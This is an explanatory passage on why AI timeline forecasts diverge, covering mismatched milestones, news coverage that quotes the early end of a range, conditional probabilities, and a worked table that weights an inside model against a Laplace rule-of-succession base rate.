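Much of the disagreement disappears once forecasters name the same milestone. AI could replace researchers without robots but would need them to fill every occupation. thezvi distinguishes between when AI gains a capability, when that capability affects the physical world, and when people can no longer change course. Someone could consistently expect automated AI research in 2027, ordinary economic growth until 2035, and human plumbers still working in 2060.

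News reports often make the dates even less clear by giving the early end of a range. Croxton (2026) cites experts in *‘I was seriously wrong’* as saying that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". Lifland could have said much the same about the Automated Coder in August, even though his median was 2030.

A forecast's probability also depends on its conditions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a one-in-three chance of a slowdown that prevents it. The overall chance is 40%. A critic who says 40% and a supporter who says 60% might then agree about the technology and differ only on whether to include the chance of a slowdown.

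The remaining disagreement is largely about how far to trust an inside model, which follows the causes of AI progress step by step, against a base rate drawn from history. One crude base rate comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which uses the number of failures so far to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened. AI research has gone about 70 years without producing a machine that can replace its researchers. The rule gives a 1 in 72 chance of such a machine in the next year, and the cumulative chance reaches 50% only around 2097.

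Now suppose an inside model gives a 60% chance by the end of 2027 and near certainty by 2035. A forecaster can average the two, weighting each by how much it seems to deserve:

| Weight on the inside model | Chance by the end of 2027 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54% | 2027 |
| 50% | 31% | 2035 at the latest |
| 20% | 13% | About 2069 |

These forecasters have the same evidence and the same two methods, yet their dates are more than forty years apart. The inside model deserves less weight if its recent predictions were far off, as Cotra's and the AI Futures Project's were, although AI advanced faster than both predicted. The base rate is also flawed because it counts 1960 and 2026 as equal attempts. AI research now uses far more people and computing power, so a base rate that counted research effort instead of years would give an earlier date.
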